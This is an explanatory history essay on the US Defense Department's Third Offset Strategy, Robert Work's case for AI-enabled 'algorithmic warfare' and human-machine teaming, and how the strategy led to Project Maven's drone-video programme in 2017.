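# Project Maven and the Third Offset Strategy

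## What was the Third Offset Strategy, and what problem was it meant to solve?

The Third Offset Strategy was a United States Department of Defense effort, between 2014 and 2018, to regain a military edge over China and Russia through new technology, new ways of fighting and new procurement methods. Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, led it and came to base it mainly on artificial intelligence (AI) and autonomous systems. In April 2017 Work founded Project Maven, a military AI programme, to analyse drone video with machine learning (software that learns from examples to recognise things). Maven, which is now much better known than the strategy, began as one of three "pathfinder" projects, small demonstrations that Work hoped would show a sceptical Pentagon that the Third Offset could produce results.

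In *Remarks by Deputy Secretary Work on Third Offset Strategy*, a speech he gave in Brussels in April 2016, Work explained that the United States would never try to match an opponent tank for tank or person for person, which he thought uneconomical and wrong for a democracy. It would instead look for a different strength to cancel, or "offset," the opponent's advantage. He counted two earlier offsets, both Cold War responses to the size of the Soviet army.

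### The two earlier offsets, and a dispute about them

Work's fullest telling of that history is in Work and Palomeros (2015), *The Third U.S. Offset Strategy and its Implications for Partners and Allies*, a speech followed by a discussion with a NATO general. When Dwight Eisenhower became president in 1953, he estimated that the West would need 92 divisions to have any chance of checking 175 Soviet ones. Europe was still rebuilding and could not pay for them. Eisenhower also feared that an American build-up on that scale would cripple the US economy, according to Gentile, Shurkin and colleagues (2021), in *A History of the Third Offset, 2014–2018*, a study by the research organisation RAND. His "New Look" policy therefore relied on nuclear weapons, including small ones for the battlefield, to deter an invasion that Western armies could not stop with conventional weapons. This worked only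 while Moscow believed the threat, and as the Soviet nuclear arsenal grew, a promise to answer a limited attack with nuclear war became less and less credible.

By the 1970s the Pentagon needed another answer. Soviet plans called for an attack in waves, with fresh forces held far behind the front to exploit any breakthrough. NATO might stop the first wave and lose to the second. In 1973 the Pentagon's advanced research agency, now DARPA, launched a planning programme that recommended conventional weapons with "near-zero miss", because a conventional warhead that lands exactly on its target can achieve much of a nuclear weapon's military effect. From 1977 Harold Brown, the secretary of defense, and William Perry, his head of research, had DARPA combine the necessary technologies in a project called Assault Breaker. Airborne sensors would find tank columns deep in the rear, and ballistic missiles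 would scatter anti-armour munitions over them. A test in New Mexico in 1982 succeeded. The same effort included stealth aircraft and AirLand Battle, the Army's 1982 doctrine that made use of the new weapons. By 1984, in Work's account, the head of the Soviet General Staff had concluded that such weapons could match the destructive effect of tactical nuclear ones.

Gentile and colleagues treat this tidy account with some suspicion. Nobody in Eisenhower's day spoke of an offset. Brown and a few others used the word for the 1970s effort, but they didn't number or capitalise it. The numbered series was largely created by people arguing for a third offset. Work himself took the idea from a talk by Paul Kaminski, a veteran of the stealth programme, that appeared on YouTube in January 2014.

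The larger difficulty is that the Warsaw Pact never invaded, so nobody can know whether either offset would have stopped it. Defenders of the second offset usually cite the 1991 Gulf War, when an American-led coalition beat a large, Soviet-style Iraqi army within six weeks. Critics answer that the Iraqi army was far weaker than the opponent the Pentagon had designed the weapons to fight. The Soviet general's verdict seems to be better evidence, since deterrence depends on what the other side's commanders believe, but it does not show that Moscow would otherwise have attacked. Stephanie O'Sullivan, a senior intelligence official who collaborated with Work, called the history a "myth" that gave people permission to think differently, and Gentile and colleagues agree that it was useful in that way. Work also based his expectation that technology would again deliver a decisive edge on this history,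 which supports it less strongly than his speeches suggest.

### The problem as Work saw it in 2014

The second offset relied on guided munitions (bombs, shells and missiles that steer themselves to a target) and the battle networks that direct them. A battle network links the sensors that find targets, the command posts where people decide what to strike, and the weapons that strike it. Work's favourite example was British air defence in 1940. Radar and lookouts spotted the German bombers, staff in underground command posts connected by telephone decided where to send the fighters, and Spitfires and anti-aircraft guns attacked the bombers. For years after 1991, only the United States could run a modern version of this across an ocean. China and Russia studied the American approach, then spent two decades building their own battle networks.

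When Eliason (2017), in *An Interview with Robert O. Work*, asked about the purpose of the strategy, Work named three things that he wanted to offset:

- Most American forces sit in the United States, so an opponent fighting near its own territory starts with the advantage in time, distance and numbers.
- China and Russia had very nearly reached parity in battle networks, and could fire guided munitions as far as the United States could.
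- Both had invested heavily in taking American networks apart, through cyber attack, electronic warfare and weapons against satellites.

Together these produce what planners call anti-access/area denial (A2/AD), the ability to keep an enemy's forces out of a region or limit what they can do once there.

In *Interview with Greg Grant*, Manea (2025) asked Grant, one of Work's closest aides, why mere parity should cause alarm, and Grant pointed to geography. In a war over Taiwan, China could mass everything it has next to its own coast, while the United States would have to haul its forces across the Pacific and operate from a small number of airfields and ports. If the weapons are equally good, the outcome depends on numbers, which favour China. American forces also deliver most of their firepower from aircraft, so Chinese missiles that can close runways and drive off aircraft carriers threaten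 the whole American way of fighting.

In *A Game-Changing Third Offset Strategy* (Hagel 2014), the speech that launched the effort, Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel blamed more than a decade of "grinding stability operations" for letting this happen. While the Pentagon focused on the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, it neglected weapons for other kinds of conflict. In 2009, for example, Robert Gates, then defense secretary, cancelled the Army's largest modernisation programme, partly because it did not suit those wars. In 2011 the Chinese military test-flew a new stealth fighter while Gates was visiting Beijing. In photographs, its cockpit looked enough like the American F-22's to deepen suspicions that China had used data stolen from US contractors.

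Gentile and colleagues present this picture as the perception of defence planners. They leave open how far China and Russia had caught up and whether American intelligence agreed. Their history relies heavily on interviews with Work and the people around him, who had a remedy to promote. Work's public claims were also more modest than "parity" implies. In January 2015 he said that the United States still had a technological margin, though it was shrinking.

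Most of the government did not share his view of China either. President Barack Obama's administration had built its policy on engagement, believing that trade and diplomacy would draw Beijing into the existing international order, and it needed Chinese help with problems such as North Korea. Only a minority of officials regarded the relationship as basically competitive. Russia's seizure of Crimea in early 2014 made it easier to talk about rivalry between great powers, but Work and others complained that the White House rejected language describing China as a potential adversary until the end of Obama's term. Even in his interview with Eliason, Work called China and Russia "pacing competitors—not adversaries". This caution ended only with the next administration and its 2018 National Defense Strategy.

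### From a think-tank report to a Pentagon initiative

Work had long been thinking about this. He retired from the Marine Corps as a colonel in 2001, after 27 years as an artillery officer, and joined a Washington think tank that had helped the Pentagon run the "20XX" series of war games against an imagined opponent modelled on a rising China. The games already featured A2/AD weapons and partly autonomous drones. He was under secretary of the Navy from 2009 to 2013, then ran another think tank, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). In January 2014 he and a colleague there, Shawn Brimley, published *20YY: Preparing for War in the Robotic Age*, which argued that the American near-monopoly on guided munitions was ending, that unmanned and autonomous systems would dominate the next era of war, and that civilian industry was driving the technology.

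On 1 May 2014 Work became deputy secretary of defense, the department's second-ranking post. He had already consulted Perry, Kaminski and other veterans of the second offset. In June he and two aides drew up five lines of effort:

1. treating China and Russia as competitors;
2. new operational concepts;
3. technological innovation;
4. war games;
5. deciding which new capabilities to reveal, so as to deter an enemy, and which to hide for use in war.

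FitzGerald and Brimley (2014), in *Press Note*, likewise trace the initiative back to Work's confirmation.

Hagel launched the effort publicly on 15 November 2014, when he signed a memo creating the Defense Innovation Initiative and gave his speech in California. He expected the initiative to develop into a third offset strategy, and he put Work in charge. Part of his argument was that, with budgets under pressure, the Pentagon could not enlarge its forces or simply outspend its rivals. He listed robotics, autonomous systems, miniaturisation, big data and advanced manufacturing such as 3D printing, but did not name artificial intelligence itself.

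Nine days later Obama announced Hagel's resignation. According to *After Hagel Exit, Innovation Drives Expected to Continue at Pentagon* (2014), from Work's former employer CNAS, analysts at the time credited Work, Hagel's deputy, with the idea and Hagel with giving him political cover. Ashton Carter succeeded Hagel in February 2015 and served until January 2017. Work stayed on as deputy under Carter and then under James Mattis until July 2017, which is one reason the Third Offset was so much his.

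### Carter's part, and the trouble with commercial technology

Carter backed Work's effort, but he had already started a different one of his own. In August 2012, when he was deputy secretary himself, he created the Strategic Capabilities Office to counter new Chinese weapons quickly by giving existing American ones new uses. The office turned the SM-6, a missile for shooting down aircraft and other missiles, into one that can also hit ships. It also set out to add a seeker to an Army ground-attack missile so that it could strike moving vessels up to 300 kilometres away. The office's budget reportedly grew from $125 million in 2014 to $530 million in 2016.

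Carter's second creation, the Defense Innovation Unit Experimental (DIUx), responded to a change that Hagel and Work had also noticed. In *Remarks on "The Path to an Innovative Future for Defense"*, Carter (2016) recalled that when he began his career in physics, most important technology originated in America, and the government sponsored much of it. Now commercial firms led, and they sold to the whole world. Silicon Valley companies had little reason to build things that only the Pentagon would buy. In 2015 Carter opened the DIUx office among them, in Mountain View, California.

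DIUx was inspired by In-Q-Tel, the venture fund the CIA set up in 1999, but it offered companies quick contracts without asking for a share of the business. After a bad start, Carter replaced its director in May 2016 with Raj Shah, who came from a cybersecurity firm, and the average time from request to contract settled at about 60 days. One typical project, worth $1.5 million, gave Navy commandos a small drone that could map a room before anyone walked in. Gentile and colleagues found no profound shift in military technology in the DIUx portfolio. Shah told them that this missed the point, because the real value lay in showing the Pentagon that it could buy things differently.

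Relying on commercial technology is a problem for an offset strategy because anyone can buy it. By Work's account, the second offset succeeded because the United States had picked a field in which the Soviet Union could not follow. Matt Turpin, a Pentagon official, illustrated the change with a talking toy bear from the 1980s. He said the government had blocked its export to the Soviet Union because of the electronics inside, whereas by the mid-2010s China would have been supplying the parts. *Closer Than You Think*, a US Army War College study by White (October 2017), warned that by soliciting companies so openly, the Pentagon might end up subsidising its rivals through espionage.

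Work accepted that he faced a world of "fast followers", but he argued that the advantage would go to whoever first combined the available technologies into a new way of fighting. He liked to cite the years before the Second World War. In remarks reported by C4ISRNET, a defence trade publication, in September 2016, he pointed out that every major power had radios, aircraft and tanks, but only Germany combined them into blitzkrieg. He added that by 1944 the Allies were doing it better than the Germans, so Germany's lead in his example lasted only a few years. He did say that the third offset would need constant renewal, a much smaller promise than the decades of superiority he credited to the second.

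### A strategy without a document

The Third Offset Strategy has no published text. Stephen Welby, the Pentagon's research chief, said in September 2016 that no such document existed in his desk or in Work's safe, C4ISRNET reported. Three years after Hagel's speech, White still judged it "more concept than strategy". Grant defended this to Manea, saying that it was never a military strategy, only a competitive one, meant to make the Pentagon's leaders concentrate on China and Russia. That is a reasonable account of what Work was doing, but it also means that nobody publicly defined success. Welby said that the department had metrics but would not discuss them openly.

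The Third Offset's leaders did not agree on what it was about. In Brussels in April 2016, Work said that its "technological sauce" would be AI and autonomy. Six months later, Carter told a Washington conference that the Pentagon was not yet certain where the offset would come from, that it might be one technology or several, and that it might not be an offset in the traditional sense. He wanted to pursue many possibilities and see which succeeded. Work had earlier said much the same. In the Work and Palomeros transcript from January 2015, he spoke of "offset strategies" in the plural, ruled out any single solution, and listed undersea drones, sea mines, railguns and lasers among the promising investments. His view narrowed after the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers, studied autonomy and persuaded him that it was the key. But the wider programme remained broad. White expected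 most of the effort to fall into six areas, and only one of them, human-machine teaming, was mainly about AI.

How central Maven was to the strategy depends on whose version one uses. In Work's 2016 version, an AI project was central. In Carter's, Maven was one of many innovations, and a late one. When Work signed Maven's founding memo in April 2017, the Strategic Capabilities Office was more than four years old and DIUx had been open for twenty months.

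## Why did its authors bet on AI and human-machine teaming?

Work's case for AI started from the parity he saw in guided munitions. If two forces can both hit almost anything they can find, at similar ranges, a slightly better missile gives neither much advantage. The advantage goes to the side with the faster battle network, which can find targets, decide what to do about them and strike first. Work thought AI could make the network faster. In May 2016, according to Defense One's *DOD's Third Offset Strategy*, he reduced the effort to one hypothesis, that progress in AI and autonomous systems would bring a new era of human-machine collaboration, in which machines help people decide, and of combat teaming, in which crewed and uncrewed systems fight together.

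Robert Work believed that the war in eastern Ukraine already showed why speed mattered. In *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work* (2015), a speech at CNAS, he described Ukrainian commanders who came under concentrated artillery fire within minutes of switching on their radios. The Russians had advanced sensors and many small drones, and they jammed satellite navigation, which made Ukrainian drones crash.

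Work called the style of fighting he wanted "algorithmic warfare." He gave the fullest account of it in *AI, Autonomy, and the Third Offset Strategy*, a chapter of the 2021 book *AI at War*. He presented it as the next evolutionary step for battle networks, which might have revolutionary results if American networks could keep up a higher tempo than any opponent's. He wrote the chapter after leaving office, and its theory is tidier than the one in his speeches.

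### How AI would speed up a battle network

The idea of tempo comes from John Boyd, an American fighter pilot and military theorist. Boyd described combat as a repeated cycle in which each side observes, orients itself (makes sense of what it has seen), decides and acts. The side that completes the cycle faster keeps changing the situation before the other has finished reacting. In CNAS's *A Joint Warfighting Concept for Systems Warfare* (2020), Work matched Boyd's steps to the four parts, or "grids", of a battle network. The table gives one use of AI in each grid, the first three from his chapter and the last from the CNAS paper.

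| Grid | Its job | A use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Observes the whole theatre | A sensor recognises objects by itself, without sending raw data to a processing centre |
| Command, control, communications and intelligence | Makes sense of the observations and decides | Software proposes courses of action for a commander to review |
| Effects | Acts, with missiles, jamming or cyber attack | A missile reports on enemy defences to the salvo behind it, which changes its plan |
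| Sustainment and regeneration | Keeps the other three running | Software predicts which parts will fail, so that crews can replace them in time |

In a hypothetical strike, sensing takes 10 minutes, video analysis 60, the decision 20 and the attack itself 10, for a total of 100 minutes. Software that cuts the analysis to 6 minutes would reduce the total to 46. The strike could then hit missile launchers that an enemy moves every hour, which the slower process would usually miss.

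Analysis is now ten times faster, but the network as a whole is only about twice as fast. Even if analysis were instant, the whole process would still take 40 minutes. The slowest step is now the human decision, which takes 20 of the 46 minutes. This is a good reason to put AI in every grid, as Work proposed, because improving only one soon stops helping. Speeding up one grid also puts more pressure on the people who approve strikes.

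All these uses are narrow, with each system doing one defined task under human supervision. The theory does not require a machine with general intelligence. Besides speed, Work expected these systems to help units keep fighting when an enemy cut their communications, and to reduce accidental attacks on friendly troops and harm to civilians.

### The five building blocks

At a defence forum in California on 7 November 2015, Work presented five kinds of technology that would make up the offset. Pellerin (2015) reported the talk for the Pentagon's news service. Work gave more examples five weeks later, in the speech at CNAS.

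1. Learning machines would deal with events too fast, or data too plentiful, for people. When a jamming aircraft met an unfamiliar enemy signal, specialists used to start on a response only after it had landed. DARPA was developing systems to find one during the flight.
2. Human-machine collaboration would help people make better decisions faster. The F-35 fighter's computers combine data from all around the aircraft and display the result inside the pilot's helmet.
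3. Machine-assisted human operations would give individual soldiers wearable electronics, head-up displays and perhaps exoskeletons. Work compared this to the warning a car gives when it drifts out of its lane.
4. Human-machine combat teaming would pair crewed and uncrewed systems, as the Army already did with its Apache helicopter and Gray Eagle drone.
5. Network-enabled autonomous weapons would share information and survive jamming and cyber attack. The Pentagon was modifying one existing weapon, the Small Diameter Bomb, to work without GPS.

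To show how these would combine, Work described a salvo of seven missiles fired at a group of ships. One missile flies high, watches how the ships defend themselves, and reports something that is not in its library. A learning machine works out what to change and suggests it to the mission commander, who adjusts the software of the next seven missiles. This depends on a network that keeps working under enemy attack, and Work admitted that many people in the Pentagon doubted that anyone could build and protect one.

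The list of technologies fit the theory only loosely. It included the F-35 helmet and the Apache pairing, which already existed. By October 2016, according to European-Security's *Deputy Secretary*, a reprinted Pentagon news report, Work had also put lasers, railguns and hypersonic missiles under the fifth heading, although none of these is a form of AI. The list was broad enough to include many projects that the armed services already wanted.

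Work's case for human-machine collaboration relied heavily on chess. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but in 2005 two amateurs with three ordinary computers won a tournament against grandmasters and supercomputers. Kasparov concluded that human strategy combined with a computer's tactical precision was stronger than either alone. Chess is weak evidence about war, however, because players see the whole board and their opponents don't jam their computers. The result also depended on people still adding something to the computers' play, which was true of chess in 2005 but may not stay true as machines improve.

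Work called the five components a hypothesis. He told the CNAS audience to expect about $12 billion to $15 billion for war games, experiments and demonstrations to test it, and no $30 billion commitment in the 2017 budget.

### Why not remove the human?

Work resisted full automation, although an argument based only on tempo seems to favour it, since people are slow. At a December 2016 event recorded in the Brookings Institution's *Investing in the Future of U.S. Defense During a Time of Transition* (2016), he said a human would make every offensive decision to use lethal force. He could imagine handing authority to machines only where machine speed was critical, as in cyber defence, electronic warfare and missile defence. The Navy's Aegis air-defence system had had an automatic mode since 1986, because no crew can deal one by one with 60 missiles arriving at two or three times the speed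 of sound.

Work's idea of a human decision was less strict than it sounds. Later in the same event, he recalled an American air commander in the Pacific in the Second World War who told his pilots to attack a carrier if they found one, otherwise a battleship, otherwise a heavy cruiser, and so on down the list. Work said the military would instruct autonomous weapons in the same way. A person would choose and rank the categories of target before the weapon had found anything, and the weapon would then find a ship that fitted them.

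Work also thought that keeping people central would be an advantage over China and Russia. Soviet planners had intended their version of a battle network to be completely automatic, and in 2015 Work quoted Russia's chief of general staff, who foresaw fully robotic units fighting independently. Work hypothesized that authoritarian governments distrust their soldiers and will try to replace them, while Americans who grew up with computers and are used to taking the initiative will get more out of the machines. One Soviet design and one Russian general's forecast are weak evidence for this. Work was confident only that the United States had this advantage at the start, and would not promise that it would last.

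### The Summer Study on Autonomy

Work often credited the Defense Science Board with the focus on AI. He told the Brookings Institution audience that the Pentagon had asked the Board how best to improve its battle networks, and that the Board had answered that AI and autonomy were the one competition the Pentagon had to dominate. The record of the Board's study differs slightly from his account.

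Inside Defense reported that Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's acquisition chief, commissioned the Board's study in a memo of 17 November 2014, two days after Hagel launched the initiative. *The Military's New Year's Resolution for Artificial Intelligence* (Tucker, 2014) quoted the memo, in which Kendall asked the Board to identify the problems the Pentagon had to solve "to permit greater operational use of autonomy". He did not ask whether autonomy was a better bet than lasers or simply buying more missiles.

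The study group then met in Irvine, California, from 17 to 28 August 2015, according to the Department of Defense's *Defense Science Board; Notice of Advisory Committee Meetings* (2015). By November, Work was citing the group's conclusions. The Board finished its report in June 2016, and the Department released it that August, according to C4ISRNET's *DoD releases autonomy study* (2016).

Gentile and colleagues write that the study "indelibly shaped" Work's thinking, but they put this in their account of the second half of 2014, when the study had hardly begun, so it cannot have inspired the original strategy. Work had already argued for a robotic future in *20YY*, ten months before Kendall's memo. The study probably turned his existing enthusiasm into the first priority and gave him an authority to quote. Work said that several other Pentagon reviews pointed the same way, which is some evidence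 for his choice. But he also said the study's members believed AI had reached an inflection point and told him they couldn't prove it.

The final report, by the Defense Science Board (2016), is more cautious than Work's summary of it. The Board distinguished automated systems, which follow fixed rules, from autonomous ones, which choose between courses of action according to their understanding of the situation. It thought autonomy was most useful where:

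- decisions must be very fast;
- data are too plentiful or too varied for people;
- communications are unreliable;
- many actions need coordinating;
- the mission is dangerous;
- the mission lasts a long time.

Its main concern was trust. Designers have to make a system reliable, and operators have to be able to tell during use whether it is still working within its competence. The first set of recommendations therefore dealt with testing, cyber security, training, governance and defence against enemy use of autonomy. The Board considered these far more important than any single programme.

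A second set consisted of ten demonstration projects, which the Board preferred to major new programmes because money was short. One would develop software to predict what supplies and repairs a force would need. In another, costing about $80 million over three years, a drone's onboard computers would sift its sensor data and transmit only what mattered, with a better than 90 per cent chance that the transmitted data included the target. The Board noted that analysts still reviewed surveillance video by hand, a job Project Maven later took on. The third set covered harder research problems, such as autonomous swarms and an early-warning system for social movements around the world.

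### Errors, and a lead that might be short

According to Work, the strategy's working definition of machine intelligence was the ability to make faster decisions "as well as, or better than, humans". He did not expect machines to be right all the time, but he reasoned that the whole force would perform better if they made decisions faster than people and at least as well.

That may be true of winning battles, but at the same error rate, a higher tempo produces more errors per day. If analysts and software in the invented network both misidentify one target in twenty, then over 100 hours without a break, handling one target at a time, the slower network strikes 60 targets and gets three wrong, while the faster one strikes 130 and gets six or seven wrong. Whether total harm rises depends on whether the faster side strikes more targets in total or just finishes the war sooner.

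A fault in widely used software can also repeat the same mistake everywhere, unlike a tired analyst's single error. At the Brookings Institution event, the journalist Sydney Freedberg mentioned drivers who follow their satellite navigation into lakes, and asked how the Pentagon would avoid decision aids that were systematically wrong. Work agreed that this was a serious problem and added that an enemy could tamper with what a machine learns. He had asked the Board for a further study of such attacks. He also wanted commanders who would consider the machine's advice and then use their own experience. That is sensible, but it takes up time that the machines were supposed to save.

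The other weakness was the technology's commercial origin. In his chapter, Work conceded that all competitors would most likely develop their own algorithmic warfare, particularly once someone had shown that it worked. He proposed dealing with a short lead by planning continuously for the "offset after next". The Strategic Capabilities Office would look for advantages within the Pentagon's current five-year budget plan, other offices would cover the following ten years, and DARPA would work on whatever came after that. He expected the next stage to be robotic warfare, with machines doing much more of the fighting.

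He was not consistent about this. In the 2020 paper for CNAS he wrote that the first nation to master human-machine teaming would have a "multi-decade advantage in battle", which is hard to reconcile with a technology that everyone can buy. He might have replied, reasonably, that training, trust and organisation are harder to copy than software. But then the advantage would come from the organisation, and AI would only provide the opportunity for it.

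### Hasik's objection: where is the theory of victory?

In *Beyond the Third Offset*, Hasik (2018), who taught at the Pentagon's National Defense University, argued that a good strategy needs "an economical theory of victory", meaning an account of how the effort leads to winning at a bearable cost. He doubted that the Third Offset had one. China's advantages are numbers and distance, and AI does not obviously cancel either. Software may help a ship choose faster which incoming missiles to shoot at, but the ship still carries a limited number of interceptors, which often cost more than the missiles they destroy. Lasers and railguns would address that problem more directly if they ever worked well.

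He also worried that China might gain most and end up offsetting the United States. If intelligent weapons become cheap and common, the ports, airbases and carriers that American forces need to fight overseas will be even easier targets. His alternative was a distant blockade of China's maritime trade, which would keep American forces out of range and require no new technology.

The best reply to Hasik is in Work's 2020 paper for CNAS, although Work did not present it as one. He wrote that algorithmic operations aim less to annihilate the enemy's forces than to make their whole operational system fail. A fast, resilient network does this by attacking the links the enemy depends on while surviving attacks on its own. If Chinese commanders expect their system to fail, they will not start the war. Theorists call this deterrence by denial. A blockade cannot deter in this way because it punishes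 an invader slowly, after the invasion. Hasik himself quoted a description of its goal as stalemate and a modified status quo.

This gives the strategy a theory of victory, but hardly an economical one. Work came closest to a cost argument in his chapter, where he pointed out that an active-duty service member costs well over $100,000 a year. Because that figure rises faster than inflation, he argued, a force built around people was becoming unaffordable. He did not show that the new networks would be cheaper, and he had no real answer to the problem of limited interceptors.

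### Was it the Revolution in Military Affairs again?

Many defence specialists had heard similar claims before. In the 1990s, advocates of a "Revolution in Military Affairs" argued that sensors, networks and precision weapons would transform war. Under George W. Bush, the Pentagon pursued much the same idea and called it "transformation". Gentile and colleagues say that faith in a few technologies such as AI recalls those buzzwords. Work's promises reminded Hasik of *Lifting the Fog of War*, a book by Admiral Bill Owens from that period, and he suspected they might prove just as elusive. He noted that Work kept insisting the offset was about new concepts and organisations but talked almost entirely about technology.

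At the Brookings Institution, Work called the Third Offset a continuation of the earlier ideas with "a little bit of a different focus", because the United States now had great-power rivals. Gentile and colleagues similarly defend the strategy by arguing that all three offsets concentrated on specific military problems, which the projects of the 1990s arguably did not.

Judging by his speeches, this defence holds for the problem Work identified but less well for his solution. He could say exactly what he wanted to offset, but he chose AI before anyone had worked out how forces would fight with it. His own outline of a warfighting concept appeared only in 2020, three years after he left the Pentagon.

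His claims also moved closer to the older ones over time. In 2015 he said that machines could reduce friction in war but never chance, and in his January 2017 interview with Eliason he said that technology affects the character of war, not its nature. By November 2021 he was advising a company that sold AI to the government and saying that AI would "change the nature of war" and remove some of its uncertainty, according to Axios' *An insider's view of "algorithmic warfare"* (2021). Owens had promised something similar twenty years earlier.

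## How did the strategy lead to Project Maven, and why did it start with drone video?

Work wanted AI in every part of the battle network, but the armed services controlled most of the forces and equipment that would have to use it. Some officials told Gentile and colleagues that the services' resistance was particularly strong. The services feared that spending on new technology would eventually leave them with fewer brigades, aircraft squadrons and ships. Grant told Manea that the Navy and Air Force clung to plans for fighting within range of China's missiles because those plans justified the ships and fighter jets they loved.

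The Navy's position is easier to sympathise with. Jim McCarthy, a retired officer who worked on the Third Offset for the Navy, told Gentile and colleagues that the Navy accepted the case for modernising and was already developing long-range missiles and unmanned vessels. But it also had to run its existing fleet and pay for ships on order. To free up serious money, it would have had to give up a whole mission. Britain's Royal Navy made this kind of sacrifice when it went largely without its own aircraft for a period to afford new carriers.

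Other officials had heard similar promises in the 1990s and expected this one to pass too. Kathryn Harris, Hagel's special assistant, recalled that many leaders "figured they could just wait this out". Their expectation was reasonable, since Carter had served only a little over two years as deputy secretary.

### The panel and the Breakfast Club

Work countered this resistance mainly through the Advanced Capabilities and Deterrence Panel, which Hagel had announced in his November 2014 speech. Work led it with O'Sullivan and Admiral James Winnefeld, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Every three months it brought together 15 to 20 senior people from the services, the regional commands and the intelligence agencies. Christine Wormuth, who attended, compared the early meetings to being told to eat her vegetables, though she later thought them important. In March 2015 Winnefeld told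 the members he had heard that many of them meant to stall, and he called this a mistake.

A working group of colonels and civilians of similar rank, known as the Breakfast Club, drafted papers for the panel, set its agenda and searched the Pentagon for ideas. It met twice a month, at 8:30 on a Wednesday morning, in a room next to Work's office. Ylli Bajraktari, one of Work's aides, estimated that at the start a third of its members believed in the Third Offset, a third were curious sceptics and a third came because they were ordered to. Grant, who directed the panel, told Manea that good ideas were common in the Pentagon but made no progress unless a senior leader adopted them. The panel was supposed to find such ideas and take them to Work, and Grant thought Maven was probably the best example.

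Both bodies gradually won people over, according to these accounts, nearly all of which come from people who ran or attended the meetings. General Paul Selva, who succeeded Winnefeld, gave some of the credit to the Islamic State group (ISIS), which had impressed officials by using drones and combined data to choose targets.

Work also had a lesson from the 1970s. According to Grant, William Perry had understood that he could not order the Air Force to drop everything for guided munitions, because the services had large inventories and had committed to purchases years ahead. Perry started small and improved the technology until the services wanted it. AI was harder to sell this way than guided munitions. Grant said that people struggled to picture what it would do for them, and that most of the Pentagon's AI efforts were "hobby projects" with no real outcome. So Work needed something that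 troops could use and understand.

### Was Maven the first concrete programme?

Work placed three pathfinder projects under the panel: a joint space operations centre, a programme against North Korean missiles, and Maven. The other two seem to be older than Maven, although people often describe Maven as the Third Offset's first concrete programme.

The Pentagon announced the space centre in September 2015, according to DoD News' *New Joint Interagency Combined Space Operations Center to be established* (2015). It would sit at an Air Force base in Colorado and help the military and the intelligence agencies share information about satellites. A year later Work called it the "first organizational construct of the third offset", C4ISRNET (2016) reported, and said its job was to command American satellites while an enemy attacked them. In April 2017, the month Maven began, the Pentagon renamed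 it the National Space Defense Center. The centre suited the strategy better than Maven did, because anti-satellite weapons were among the things Work had set out to offset.

The missile project was more clearly a technology programme than the command centre, and it used AI. Gentile and colleagues call it Special Program Missile Defeat and describe it as an effort to use machine learning to help analysts get more from spy-satellite images of North Korea. They give no further detail because the rest is classified. It is probably the project in Defense One's *The Increasingly Automated Hunt for Mobile Missile Launchers* (2016), which appeared a year before Maven. That software was meant to find the trucks from which North Korea launches missiles. In March 2016, the Pentagon had little warning before one of these trucks fired two missiles into the Sea of Japan. Work had already mentioned the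 effort in an interview in November 2015. By June 2018 there were several secret programmes of this kind, according to a Reuters report in The Japan Times (2018).

Even Maven was not entirely new. Its director, Air Force Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, told OTH (2018), a military journal, that it "was a project that already existed" in the Strategic Capabilities Office, where Will Roper's staff were applying AI to overhead imagery. Shanahan's team began working with them. The journal failed to record the start of the conversation, so it is unclear whether he meant that the name already existed or only the work.

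Allen (2017), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, called Maven the Pentagon's first attempt to use deep learning that matched the best commercial standard in a combat theatre. Deep learning, the method behind most modern image recognition, uses a layered network of simple calculations that adjusts itself to fit a large number of examples. As far as the public record shows, Allen's description is correct, which makes Maven the first of Work's AI projects meant for troops in a current war and the first that outsiders could follow.

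### Cukor's proposal

The idea for Maven came from the office of the under secretary of defense for intelligence. Shanahan joined its staff in 2015 and found analysts watching screens for 12 hours at a time. In *AI and Defense Innovation, With Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan* (Atkinson and Whisman, 2021), he recalled giving the problem to a Marine colonel on his staff. The Pentagon had excellent research laboratories, but they found nothing it could put into use within six months to a year. Companies then told them about computer vision, software that recognises objects in images.

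The colonel was Drew Cukor, whose background was in the wars that Hagel blamed for distracting the Pentagon. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book on Maven, reports that a few months after the attacks of September 2001, Cukor was in Afghanistan keeping lists of al-Qaeda targets in Excel and drawing the links between them in PowerPoint. Ten years later he helped bring in software from Palantir, a data-analysis company. The software showed that American forces had raided one location at least 20 times.

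Cukor proposed using AI to analyse drone video. Work was enthusiastic and asked for a demonstration, so a colleague of Cukor's went to San Francisco and paid a startup $120,000 to train a model on unclassified footage. The model put a white dot on the screen whenever a chosen kind of object appeared. The demonstration impressed Work, although it showed only that software could find a chosen object in sample footage, and could not show that the software would make analysts faster or work on footage of unfamiliar terrain.

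Maven came only partly from the Third Offset. Manson told The Wire China that Cukor attended the Breakfast Club and tried out ideas there. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), she said that officials had been looking for an AI project since 2016, mainly because they were worried about a war with China. So the strategy created the demand for a demonstration and supplied a powerful sponsor, while the problem and the proposed solution came from people trying to cope with drone footage. Work might well have chosen a different demonstration if Cukor had brought him something else.

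### The memo of 26 April 2017

By the time Work signed the founding memo, Mattis had replaced Carter as secretary, and Work was staying on only until the Senate confirmed his successor. Breaking Defense reported that he had stopped giving speeches and interviews but still had a chance to carry his favourite projects into the new administration.

The Department of Defense's memo, *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), is just over a page long. Work wrote that the Pentagon had to use AI more effectively to keep its advantage over "increasingly capable adversaries and competitors", and that it had to move much faster. He did not mention the Third Offset, China or Russia. The team's general purpose was to quickly turn the Pentagon's enormous volume of data into usable intelligence.

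Its first task was much narrower. It would help with, or automate, the processing, exploitation and dissemination (PED) of video from small and medium-altitude drones in the campaign against ISIS. PED is the work of turning raw sensor data into intelligence and passing it to those who need it. The first software would detect objects, classify them and alert an analyst. Work set out three jobs:

1. organise the labelling of data, and develop, buy or adapt algorithms;
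2. work out how much computing power the team needed and how to get it;
3. build the software into existing programmes of record, meaning those with their own approved line in the long-term budget, in "sprints" of 90 days.

If this went well, the team would move on to other kinds of intelligence. Work also told the team to consolidate all existing AI projects in defence intelligence. This was a very large job for a group that, according to Allen, began with six people, none of them an expert in AI.

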